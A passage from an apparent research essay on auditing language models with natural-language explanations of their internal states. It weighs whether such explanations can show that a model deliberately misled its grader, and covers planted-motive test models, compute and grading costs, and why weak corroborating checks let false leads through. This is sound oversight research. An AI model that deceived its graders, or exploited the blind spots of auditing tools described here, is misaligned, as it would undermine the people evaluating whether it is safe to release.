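The objection has more force for one-claim rivals. Denamganaï could label a rival false because its content was absent from the conversation. No such label exists for "the model meant to mislead its grader" and "the model followed a habit learned in training". This gap is serious because, as Denamganaï also shows, reading NLA text with the transcript can improve on reading the transcript alone only for claims the transcript leaves open, so the claims that most need an NLA are also the hardest to check.

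Auditors can get partial evidence by measuring how often explanations are wrong on models with planted motives, where the right answer is known, although these error rates may not carry over to motives that arise naturally. If auditors can't get these error rates, they can limit the claim to an effect they have tested, such as "suppressing this state made the model more willing to help with misuse".

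### Whether the standards cost too much

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs training one NLA on Gemma-3-27B with reinforcement learning. Each explanation takes about 500 output tokens, and they consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Most of the requirements take less compute than explaining a whole transcript. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Fifty explanations take about 25,000, so producing that many for each of 150 more control transcripts would take 3.75 million. With 200 controls and the same 4% rate, the interval would narrow from 0.5–13.7% to about 1.7–7.7%. Denamganaï ran all the rival experiments on a single AMD graphics processor, though for a much smaller model than Opus 4.6.

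The larger demand is on human time. To show that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, it must grade about 3,000 negative explanations without an error, and reading them at a minute each takes 50 hours. That is a small amount of time for a claim that helps decide whether to release a frontier model, but it would be unreasonable for every lead in an audit. For those leads, Anthropic's controls show that transcripts from real use can provide much of the evidence instead.

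### Whether corroboration makes accuracy unimportant

The most practical objection is that the accuracy of NLA text shouldn't matter, because auditors use the text to find something and then confirm it with another method. This is right when the second method is decisive, as the search of the training data was for Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

Most checks on internal states are weaker. Suppose a check confirms 90% of true leads and 5% of false ones. If half of the NLA's leads are true, then 95% of the confirmed leads will be true:

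0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If only a tenth of the leads are true and the check is the same, 67% of the findings it corroborates would be true. The accuracy of the explanations stops mattering only when the check never confirms a false lead.

The check may also confirm less than the explanation claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA text and SAE features, but note that the NLA's claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. If a deception feature is active on a passage, that supports the claim that something there relates to deception, but not the more specific claim that the model is trying to deceive its grader.

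Auditors can corroborate only what appears in the NLA's text. If the text omits a suspicion or a motive, they may never run a second method that would have detected it. Auditors who use NLA text to decide where to look should therefore also run the second method on some transcripts where the text showed nothing unusual.
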